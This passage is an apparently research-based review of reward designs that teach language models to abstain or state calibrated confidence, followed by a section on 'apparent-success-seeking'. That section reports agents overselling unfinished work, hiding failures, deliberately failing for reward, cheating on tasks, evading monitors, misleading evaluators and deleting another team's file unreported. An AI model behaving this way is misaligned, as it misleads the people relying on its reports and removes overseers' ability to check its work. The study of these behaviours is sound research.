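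Bottman and Oblomkov found independent support for training in stages in the logic task described earlier, where one verdict always earned a partial reward. When they set a low reward for justifying the other verdict from the start, the model came to give that verdict in only 4% to 15% of the cases where it was correct, though the rate later partly recovered. When they first trained the model to produce valid justifications and then lowered that reward, the rate stayed at 67% or higher in all three runs. The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it once the model's answers have improved.

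### When there are no abstentions to reward

The first stage can also be too lenient. Gao and colleagues' Llama model stopped abstaining entirely during a first stage with purely binary rewards, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

A very low abstention rate has nearly the same effect. Before training, Granite abstained on 0.03% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. When Jha and colleagues trained it with an abstention reward of −0.25, its accuracy rose from 46% to 66%, but its abstention rate fell to zero.

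They attribute this to too little exploration, though the reward probably contributed. Answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence was above 37.5%, and 46% of its attempts were already correct, so abstaining would have increased the expected reward only on the harder problems.

The usual remedy is to teach abstention by supervised fine-tuning first. Jha and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the answers in the fine-tuning data with "I don't know", then used reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5. On MATH, the model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Reinforcement learning alone had given 66% right and 34% wrong, so the model that learned to abstain had 8 percentage points fewer wrong answers but 31 points fewer right ones. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, that model scores higher only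 when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about four points.

Replacing only the answers the model had got wrong with "I don't know" worked even worse, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. About 60% of the fine-tuning answers were then "I don't know", and Jha and colleagues suspect the model never recovered from so many.

A model that already abstains sometimes may not need this preparation. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to abstain on unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. About 30% of the reinforcement learning questions were unanswerable. Abstaining on these earned 0.3 points, plus 0.7 for a correct explanation. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

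| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | Needless abstention | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Both, no unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

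Reinforcement learning alone raised abstention on unanswerable questions almost as much as supervised training and reinforcement learning together. The model already abstained on 9.4% of these questions before training, so reinforcement learning had some abstentions to reward. But the model almost never explained the problem correctly before training, and the supervised examples made a large difference to its explanations.

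Without the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, needless abstention rose to 36.2% and accuracy fell to 46.1%. With the penalty, however, abstaining on an answerable question scores lower than a wrong answer. The reward trains a model to recognize unanswerable questions, but could discourage it from abstaining when it lacks a particular fact.

### Accuracy costs and transfer

A model trained to abstain on one kind of question can also start abstaining on others, where it is less useful. Gao and colleagues trained Llama on Natural Questions and tested it on biomedical questions (BioASQ), school science (ARC-Challenge), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

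| Test | Before training | Binary reward | Fixed ternary reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 / 0.3 | 66.0 / 34.0 / 0.0 | 39.0 / 4.0 / 57.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 / 32.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.7 / 18.0 / 0.3 | 82.4 / 17.6 / 0.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 / 18.1 | 80.0 / 10.9 / 9.1 |
| GSM8K | 83.7 / 15.8 / 0.5 | 85.2 / 14.8 / 0.0 | 85.5 / 11.5 / 3.0 | 86.1 / 12.6 / 1.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 64.3 / 33.6 / 2.1 | 63.2 / 36.8 / 0.0 | 53.4 / 18.5 / 28.1 | 62.5 / 26.2 / 11.3 |

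The fixed ternary reward lowered accuracy by about 10 to 17 points on three of the four tests, while KARL kept it within 2 points of the starting level or improved it. Both transferred well to GSM8K, where the model was usually right and seldom abstained.

Supervised fine-tuning can transfer far worse. R-Tuning, a method that relabels questions a model can't answer with "I don't know", made Llama abstain on 87.8% of ARC-Challenge questions in Gao and colleagues' tests. In Wei and colleagues' tests, R-Tuning led to abstention on 91.3% of GSM8K questions and correct answers on 2.4%. TruthRL got 84.6% right, slightly above the model's 83.0% before this training.

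Abstain-R1 also transferred to two unseen test sets, where abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% on the first and from 82.3% to 91.4% on the second. Accuracy on answerable questions, which was reported for the first set, hardly changed.

A developer who needs very few errors might still prefer the fixed ternary reward to KARL. On BioASQ, training with the ternary reward gave accuracy 18.7 points lower than KARL's and an error rate 5.5 points lower. That trade is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 3.4 times the credit for a correct one, which could be reasonable for a medical question.

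## Training with rewards for accurate stated confidence

A ternary reward trains a model with one fixed penalty for wrong answers. A medical service with a 90% confidence threshold and a quiz app with a 20% threshold would therefore need separately trained models.

One alternative is to leave abstention until after training, as Che and colleagues did. If the model states the probability that each answer is right, the user or a later rule can filter the answers by that probability. This helps only if the probabilities are accurate, and a binary reward does not depend on them.

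### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. One proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

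Suppose a model is right 30% of the time. If it states 30%, its expected Brier score is

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

If it states 90%, the expected score is

0.3 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.003 + 0.567 = 0.57

Overclaiming costs 0.36, which is the square of the 60-point exaggeration. Underclaiming by the same amount would cost just as much.

The Brier score alone is a poor reward, however, because it doesn't measure how often the model is right. A model can get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

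### Adding the Brier score to correctness

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined the two goals. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If a model is right with probability p and says so honestly, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The model that is right 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.27 if it states 90%. Stating the true probability p gives an average reward of p², which increases with p, so the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true probability. Damani and colleagues prove this, but their proof doesn't guarantee that training will find that strategy.

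The reward also weakens the incentive to make guesses that are unlikely to be right. Under a binary reward, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 more on average than "I don't know". Under this reward, it scores only 0.0025 more than "I don't know" at 0% confidence. Guessing still scores higher, but the difference is so small that training puts much less pressure on the model to stop abstaining on questions it has little chance of getting right.

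Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They also trained versions on mathematics. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten confidence bands.

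| Training data and reward | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error | Accuracy, other subjects | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics, binary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
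| Mathematics, with Brier term | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the subject the model trained on, the Brier term lowered accuracy by less than a point and greatly improved calibration. On other subjects, the binary reward made calibration worse than before training, while the Brier term roughly halved calibration error.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. When the HotpotQA model trained with the binary reward had to do this analysis before stating its confidence, its calibration error only fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

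A reward for abstaining taught the model much less about confidence. Damani and colleagues trained another copy with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. When they told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its calibration error was 0.31. They argue this is because such a reward only teaches the model whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

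The averages for other subjects hide both large overconfidence and large underconfidence. On SimpleQA, the HotpotQA model with the Brier term was right 12.1% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it was right 91.3% of the time and had an error of 0.30. If nearly all the error on each test was in one direction, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. The model was still far too confident about obscure facts, where abstention matters most.

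### The same reward from the abstention side

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, started from the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed. They put a randomly chosen confidence threshold in each training prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to match it. This failed because the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it declined too many questions even at a threshold of zero.

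They then had the model state its confidence and averaged the reward over every threshold it might face. For a threshold t, they gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for an abstention. The model counted as abstaining whenever its stated confidence was below t. If all thresholds from 0 to 1 are equally likely, a stated confidence of q earns 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the same reward that Damani and colleagues used. The Brier term therefore trains a model to state confidences that work well for users with many different thresholds.

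Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with a reward for accurate stated confidence. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, it got 39.5% right, compared with 36.1% for a copy trained with a binary reward. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, scoring 0.90 compared with the copy's 0.79, where 0.5 is chance.

The headline result is that a variant of this small model reduced hallucination more than GPT-5 did, with a gain of 0.806 against 0.207. The gain is the logarithm of the factor by which a model improves its own ratio of right to wrong answers when it can withhold doubtful ones. But GPT-5 started with a much better ratio, getting 68.0% of the problems right against the variant's 38.5%. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-5 still averaged about 2.6 right answers for each wrong one when it could withhold answers, and the variant about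 1.4.

The skill transferred only partly to factual recall. On SimpleQA, the model was right 5.8% of the time. A 50% confidence cutoff kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 54.0% of the questions, so wrong answers must have passed the cutoff on at least 40% of all questions. That was a large improvement from at least 79% before this training, but most of the answers that passed the cutoff were still wrong.

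### Following a threshold in the prompt

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports success with the version that puts a threshold in the prompt. It traces the earlier failure to the same distortion that Che and colleagues describe, in which GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the effect of the penalty's size in groups with only two kinds of outcome. Groups with all three outcomes were rare, so the model had little chance to learn what the threshold meant.

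Removing the division restored the signal but made training unstable, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points at a threshold of 90% and grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%. The researchers therefore scaled down the rewards during training, most at high thresholds. At 90%, a correct answer initially earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 9, but by the end these had shrunk to 0.1 and 0.9. The ratio stayed the same, so answering still had a positive expected reward only above 90% confidence.

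A fixed penalty trains a model for one threshold, but this model can be given a new threshold with each question. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90% increased Qwen3-4B's abstention rate from about 19% to about 49%, averaged across eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted from about 68% to 81%. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from roughly 55 to 41 and wrong answers from roughly 26 to 10. A model trained with TruthRL's fixed penalty hardly responded to the threshold. At a threshold of zero, where the model is meant to answer everything, it got 57.4% right, close to the 58.2% of a copy trained with a binary reward.

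The accuracy of the model's attempts rises with the level the user requests but doesn't always reach it. If 81% of attempts are right when the user asked for 90%, the matching penalty of 9 points for a wrong answer means each attempt loses about 0.9 points on average, so abstaining on everything would have scored better. The shortfall was worst on obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, a larger, 30-billion-parameter model could answer 8.3% of the questions correctly, and the accuracy of its attempts fell short of the requested level by 37 percentage points on average.

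Neither this method nor stated confidence is clearly better overall. On a score averaged over ten thresholds, stated confidence did slightly better with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.235 against 0.214), and the threshold method did better with the larger one (0.261 against 0.236). The threshold method allowed finer control, because the model trained to state its confidence used only multiples of 10%, so a cutoff of 83% had the same effect as one of 90%.

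### When failing on purpose pays

A badly designed confidence reward can make failing worthwhile for a model, because a guaranteed failure is easy to predict. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) worked out when this happens in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* and tested their analysis on three small models.

Suppose the reward follows a proper scoring rule, and higher confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one. A model then can't increase its expected reward by deliberately answering wrong, as long as a correct answer stated with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. The table applies this condition to three rewards. The last column gives the expected reward of a model that is right 30% of the time and states 30% confidence.

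| Reward | Correct answer at 0% confidence | Wrong answer at 0% confidence | Honest answer at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier score | −1 | 0 | −0.21 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 0 | 0 | +0.09 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −1 | 0 | −0.12 |

Under the first and third rewards, the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0. With the doubled Brier score, an honest answer has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is positive only when p is above 50%. Damani and colleagues had proved a similar condition for rewards that add a fixed bonus for correctness to a scoring rule. Their condition also rules out the logarithmic score, another proper rule, because the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Excluding confidence values very close to 0 and 1 can fix this.

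Training on the Brier score alone reduced accuracy to almost zero in all three models. The doubled Brier score had more selective effects. In one group of eight rollouts, a Qwen model guessed "Hog" twice, at 60% and 70% confidence, and gave replies such as "Unknown" at 0% the other six times. The next table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions on HotpotQA questions from which Tan and colleagues had removed both needed sources. The wrong-answer percentages are what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.

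| Reward | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4 / 62.0 / 26.6 | 9.3 / 49.0 / 41.7 |
| Binary | 21.3 / 72.7 / 6.0 | 16.9 / 82.8 / 0.3 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 18.9 / 56.1 / 25.0 | 21.0 / 75.7 / 3.3 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 13.8 / 33.6 / 52.6 | 6.7 / 26.0 / 67.3 |

A language model judged which responses were abstentions. A second judge counted more of them, but the rewards ranked in the same order.

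Tan and colleagues call the behavior in the last row reward hacking because their grader counts an abstention as a wrong answer, but a user might well prefer this behavior. Most of both models' failures were open abstentions. The reward favored abstaining below 50% confidence, as does a ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1. If a wrong answer loses one point, the doubled Brier score gives both models their best net score in the table.

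Rewarding accurate stated confidence can also severely reduce accuracy. When Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on difficult mathematics with the doubled Brier score, its accuracy fell to almost zero even on the easier problems, while a binary reward gave 39% to 53%. This looks much like the collapse into constant abstention that can happen under ternary rewards.

The safe reward, with a single Brier term, had mixed effects on abstention. Qwen3 4B abstained almost as often as before training, as one might expect given how little reward a hopeless guess gets. Gemma nearly stopped abstaining, and its wrong answers rose from 49.0% to 75.7%. But its stated confidence on these questions averaged about 27%, compared with 98% under the binary reward. Whether the Brier term prevented the harm in Gemma's case depends on what the 27% means and how users act on it.

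### What a low number tells the user

Stated confidence may reflect a model's commitment to its answer more than its knowledge. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models' stated confidence matched whether they later stood by an answer or abstained better than it matched whether the answer was right. Whether a model kept or withdrew its answer also explained much more of the variation in its internal activity after answering than whether the answer was right (0.49 against 0.06).

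Stated confidence of this kind could predict abstention well and still be high when the model is committed to a wrong answer. The Brier term should counteract this because it penalizes the gap between stated confidence and correctness. The SimpleQA results suggest that what a model learns this way on documents or mathematics carries over only partly to obscure facts.

Training can also reinforce a misunderstanding of the scale. In a few of Tan and colleagues' runs, the model explained that a source directly supported its answer but then stated a confidence of 10 out of 100, probably because it took the scale to run from 0 to 10. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids stated numbers by applying a Brier penalty to the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, and keeps a separate reward for abstaining.

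Accurate stated confidence is useful only if it influences the reader. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people said they would use confidence to decide which answers to check. Reacting to imagined cases, they mostly accepted low confidence on a correct answer, but said that high confidence on a wrong one would damage their trust and discourage them from using the system again. In an experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants rated their confidence in a model's responses on a five-point scale. The average was 3.58 at baseline and between 3.44 and 3.62 with three displays of uncertainty, and the differences were not statistically significant.

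Neither result shows that people treat a wrong answer stated with low confidence the same way as "I don't know". A doubtful answer can be more useful than an abstention because it gives the reader something to check. It can also do more harm, since the reader may forget the stated confidence and remember only the answer, or copy the answer into a document without it.

In one example, Damani and colleagues asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The binary-trained model named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The model trained with the Brier term answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek", noted that this was not a well-known name in oceanography, and stated 25% confidence. A developer who withheld answers with stated confidence below 50% would have turned this second answer into an abstention, but with a cutoff of 20% the user would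 have received the wrong name.

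## Whether lost abstention is part of a general pressure to look successful

The rewards described so far apply to questions whose answers a program can check. Developers also train models to carry out long tasks, such as rewriting a piece of software, and to report on the result. In such a report, a model can hide a failure, much as it can guess at a question it can't answer. If both habits come from a general pressure to look successful, rewarding abstention on factual questions would reduce guessing without removing that pressure.

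### Two hypotheses

The local hypothesis, which builds on Kalai and colleagues' argument, is that models stop abstaining because graders give no credit for "I don't know" on questions a model must answer from memory. A failed programming task has a different grader, so the hypothesis makes no prediction about how the same model would report that failure.

The general hypothesis is that training rewards whatever a grader takes for success. Admitting ignorance, reporting a failure and disclosing an obstacle all make a response look less successful, so training should make all three rarer. Ryan Greenblatt makes this case in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay based mostly on experience with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He calls the tendency "apparent-success-seeking".

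Opus 4.5 often left out parts of large tasks, and tended to skip the harder ones, then presented a long list of what it had done as if the work were complete. When told to convert a program to a new way of handling simultaneous operations, it added new functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In another case, a setup script printed errors and the model reported that the task was done. Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job. Such an admission is the closest equivalent to "I don't know" in this kind of work.

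In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes a patchwork of habits that earned reward in training, not a hidden plan. The essay attributes these habits mainly to reinforcement learning that uses tasks whose results are hard to check. A reply to the essay on the forum LessWrong summarizes the argument as follows. Training can favor one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On hard-to-check tasks, graders can't tell work that succeeds from work that only looks successful, so both earn the same reward. Looking successful usually takes less effort, so training drifts towards it.

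Another reply in the LessWrong discussion extends the idea to hallucinated answers. It cites the AA-Omniscience benchmark as a sign that reinforcement learning reduces the willingness to admit ignorance more than it reduces errors. This is weak support, since the benchmark compares finished models that differ in many ways. A better example comes from the head of a company that uses AI to look for security flaws. When the models find nothing wrong with a program, they tend to report trivial non-problems instead of saying they found nothing.

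### The incentive the two behaviors share

The argument about hard-to-check tasks doesn't apply directly to factual questions. A program can easily tell a right birthday from a confident wrong one by comparing it with the known date. Guessing still increases reward because guesses are sometimes right, even though the grader never marks a wrong answer as correct.

The arithmetic is nevertheless the same. Suppose an agent has failed at a task and can either admit it, for a reward of 0, or claim success. The grader believes the false claim with probability f and gives it 1 point. If the grader catches the claim, the agent loses L points. Claiming success then has a positive expected reward when

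f > L/(1 + L)

The threshold for making a false claim is the same as the threshold for guessing, except that the chance of fooling the grader replaces the chance of being right. Without a penalty, any chance of fooling the grader makes the false claim worthwhile. If the grader misses one false claim in five, a false claim earns 0.2 points on average with no penalty and loses 2.2 points on average with a penalty of 3.

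The two cases need different fixes, however. Better checking lowers f, and a grader that catches every false claim removes the incentive to make one, even without a penalty. Better checking can't lower the chance that a guess at a birthday is right, so factual questions need a penalty or some credit for abstaining. But a penalty works poorly when the grader misses most failures. If false claims pass 90% of the time, they still earn 0.6 points on average with a penalty of 3. Ternary rewards could therefore work well for facts and badly for reports on work that nobody can check.

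The same incentive could also produce separate habits. A model could learn to guess on factual questions and separately learn to oversell its code, because each behavior was rewarded in its own part of training. The stronger version of the general hypothesis is that training produces one habit, which then spreads to situations where it was never rewarded. In that case, models that guess more should also oversell more, and training that reduces one behavior should reduce the other.

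The hypothesis also suggests that when a model's output hides a failure, the failure should often be detectable in its internal activity. This third prediction is less decisive, because a model that had merely learned to guess in exams might also represent internally that it was guessing. Such a signal would rule out simple error, but it wouldn't by itself show that guessing and overselling have the same source.

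### An early experiment on misled evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the incentive to look successful before the current generation of agents. The researchers used human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave human evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and compared these judgments with the true answers.

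Training made the evaluators more likely to approve the outputs but didn't make the outputs more correct. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. On the reading questions, the trained model learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and faulty programs passed the evaluators' simple tests more often.

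Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, so the experiment is good evidence that training with a fallible grader can teach a model to look successful. It is weaker evidence about abstention, which the researchers didn't measure. It also concerns wrong answers that become more persuasive, whereas a model that abstains less may give more wrong answers without making any of them more convincing.

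### Replies to the general hypothesis

In the LessWrong discussion, an employee of an AI company accepts many of Greenblatt's observations but objects to the impression they leave. The employee says that current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked directly. Greenblatt had also noticed that Opus 4.5, when asked whether it had followed all the instructions, typically said at once that it hadn't. Concealing a failure until someone asks directly is a milder fault than continuing to lie, but it still misleads everyone who doesn't ask.

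Others reply that many of these failures partly reflect limited ability. A model may leave a task unfinished because it has lost track of it, and may fail to mention a flaw because it never noticed it. Greenblatt concedes that limited ability is often hard to tell apart from a pressure to look successful. Some cases also have a narrower explanation. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for more text, as if training had penalized going over that limit. A habit of stopping early would produce unfinished work without any general pressure to look successful, although it wouldn't explain why the model called the work finished.

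The essay also describes unusual use. Greenblatt ran agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities, and expects the problems to be rarer in ordinary programming. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), inspired by the essay, examines how common they are. Transluce, a research organization, used a language model to check 8,600 real programming sessions for overselling and for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens the review of its work without permission. Some sessions came from a public collection and the rest from Transluce's own work. A case counted as severe if the behavior was blatant or had serious consequences.

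| Sessions | Severe overselling | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 0.1% | 0.0% |

A rate of 1.8% is about 86 of the 4,788 public sessions that the judge scored for overselling. Overselling therefore occurs but is uncommon, at least in its severe form. The rate differs greatly between the two collections, which suggests that it depends heavily on the tasks, the users or the choice of model. Zhang warns against comparing models in these data because each worked on a different set of tasks.

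Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the problems will shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, and a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. However, Greenblatt expects them to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge. That would make the general hypothesis harder to test with factual questions, which are among the easiest tasks to check. Developers could restore abstention on those questions while models continued to overstate their success on harder work.

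### Whether the behaviors move together

In the broadest comparison, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, June 2026) ranked 13 of the company's models on each of 33 tests of honesty, safety and related behavior. It then calculated how closely the rankings matched, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

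Across the 528 pairs of tests, the average correlation was 0.107. Shuffling the scores at random gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95% of trials, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is weak, and it fell to 0.063 after adjustment for the models' general ability. A single underlying score explained 28.2% of the differences between models, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data.

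These figures fit neither a single disposition that controls everything nor complete independence. The average correlation may be weak partly because the tests are poor. Two tests meant to measure reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, didn't correlate strongly with each other. All 13 models also came from one company, which probably trained them in similar ways.

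The tests included the science questions from AbstentionBench. Scores on these correlated with scores on OpenAI's internal test of how models handle missing information, so recognizing unanswerable questions seems to be a fairly consistent trait. It is less clear whether this trait goes with honest reporting. Jagadeesh and colleagues list tests of deception, factual accuracy, false claims of real-world experience and harmful sycophancy among those most closely tied to the shared score, but they don't list AbstentionBench.

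One result favors the general hypothesis more strongly. Models that made their assumptions and uncertainty more visible in conversation also did better on OpenAI's internal test of factual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93. But this was the highest of many correlations, and with only 13 models, some would be high by chance. A model can also score well on this test because it knows more, without being more willing to abstain.

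Mythos 5.1 abstained less on factual questions than Mythos 5, but Anthropic's system card for the newer model reports fewer false claims of completed work. If a general disposition to look successful caused both behaviors, they should have improved or worsened together. They could still share a cause if Anthropic trained specifically against false completion claims and did nothing similar for factual questions.

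*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card that OpenAI published for those two models in November. Both scored about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A model that knows why part of a task failed and doesn't mention it withholds the same kind of information as one that guesses instead of admitting ignorance.

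A few weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models in an outside test, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%, followed by Grok 4.7, at 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

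In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that cheating in Gray Swan's tests includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using and finished without filing a report.

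The two findings about GPT-6.2 Astra are compatible because Gray Swan compared it with rival models, while OpenAI compared it with its predecessor. An agent can also do most of a task honestly and leave out the part that went wrong, which needn't count as cheating. The results fit Greenblatt's expectation that developers will first fix the failures that are easiest to measure. However, Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, so its low rate of cheating may not hold in ordinary use.

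Setting Gray Swan's figures beside the AA-Omniscience results gives a rough comparison between guessing and cheating.

| Developer | Hallucination rate on facts | Runs in which agents cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5: 49%; Fable 5.1: 69% | Opus 5.5: 4.1%; Fable 5.2: 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon: 4%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 11% | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6% |

Google's recent models are far more willing to abstain than Anthropic's, but Google's agents cheat more. If one disposition largely determined both behaviors, the same developer should do worse on both. The comparison is limited because only Opus 5.5 appears in both columns, and Google's models within one generation may differ a good deal. The table is evidence against a dominant shared disposition, but there could still be a weak one that each developer's other choices can outweigh.

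### Whether training for honesty transfers

Correlations can miss a shared disposition if developers have already repaired some of its effects. Training a model to be honest in one setting and testing it in another avoids that problem. Jagadeesh and colleagues did this with conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and willingness to accept correction. In one training example, a user can't find a medical study that the model cited earlier and asks about it. The model earns a higher reward if it withdraws the claim and doesn't invent a replacement.

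The researchers trained one model with 5% of its ordinary reinforcement learning data replaced by these conversations, and another for the same amount on ordinary data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

Another version used only conversations about health and improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. One of these tests used programming tasks with no legitimate solution, on which a model should report failure instead of cheating. The score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher is better). Health conversations contain no programming, so the model can't have learned this from similar examples.

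The improvement came from the reward rather than the conversations. Training on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness didn't significantly improve any of the ten tests checked, while training with the original reward significantly improved seven.

The effects of training a model to behave badly also spread beyond the trained task. When the researchers taught a model to give bad medical advice, its scores fell on general tests unrelated to medicine. The scores fell much less for a model that had already gone through the honesty training. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training later developed more serious misbehavior.

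These experiments are the best evidence that honesty in different settings has something in common, but they don't show that ordinary training weakens it in all those settings at once. The effects of a reward for honesty might spread to other settings because the reward is broad and consistent, while a binary reward on factual questions might change only how a model answers factual questions.

Part of the improvement came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. To separate the two effects, Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the models only on cases that neither had refused. The first two rows of the table cover traits that the training rewarded directly.

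| Test | Refusals | Score where neither model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 2.1% → 3.2% | 0.377 → 0.544 |
| Openness about uncertainty | 2.9% → 3.4% | 0.331 → 0.479 |
| Impossible programming tasks | 3.4% → 1.7% | 0.145 → 0.364 |
| Deceptive use of tools | 14.5% → 30.6% | 0.050 → 0.122 |
| Deception in written reasoning | 11.5% → 17.7% | 0.613 → 0.610 |
| Scheming | 27.3% → 37.4% | 0.549 → 0.551 |

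Refusals can't explain the improvement on programming, since they became rarer. On the last two tests, by contrast, the scores hardly changed once the refusals were gone. The programming result is also less certain than it looks, because in a separate analysis of such tasks the rate of misbehavior fell only from 49.7% to 47.3%.

Whether the training restored abstention is unknown. Jagadeesh and colleagues used AbstentionBench to compare the 13 existing models but give no abstention score for the ones they trained, and their count of refusals combines those made from ignorance with those made for safety. Their examples point to more hedging as well as more withdrawn claims. In one, a user with itchy eyes every spring demands a definite diagnosis. The ordinary model replies that it is classic hay fever. The trained model calls seasonal allergies the best fit but adds that it can't be certain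 online, which is more honest but still offers a diagnosis instead of abstaining.

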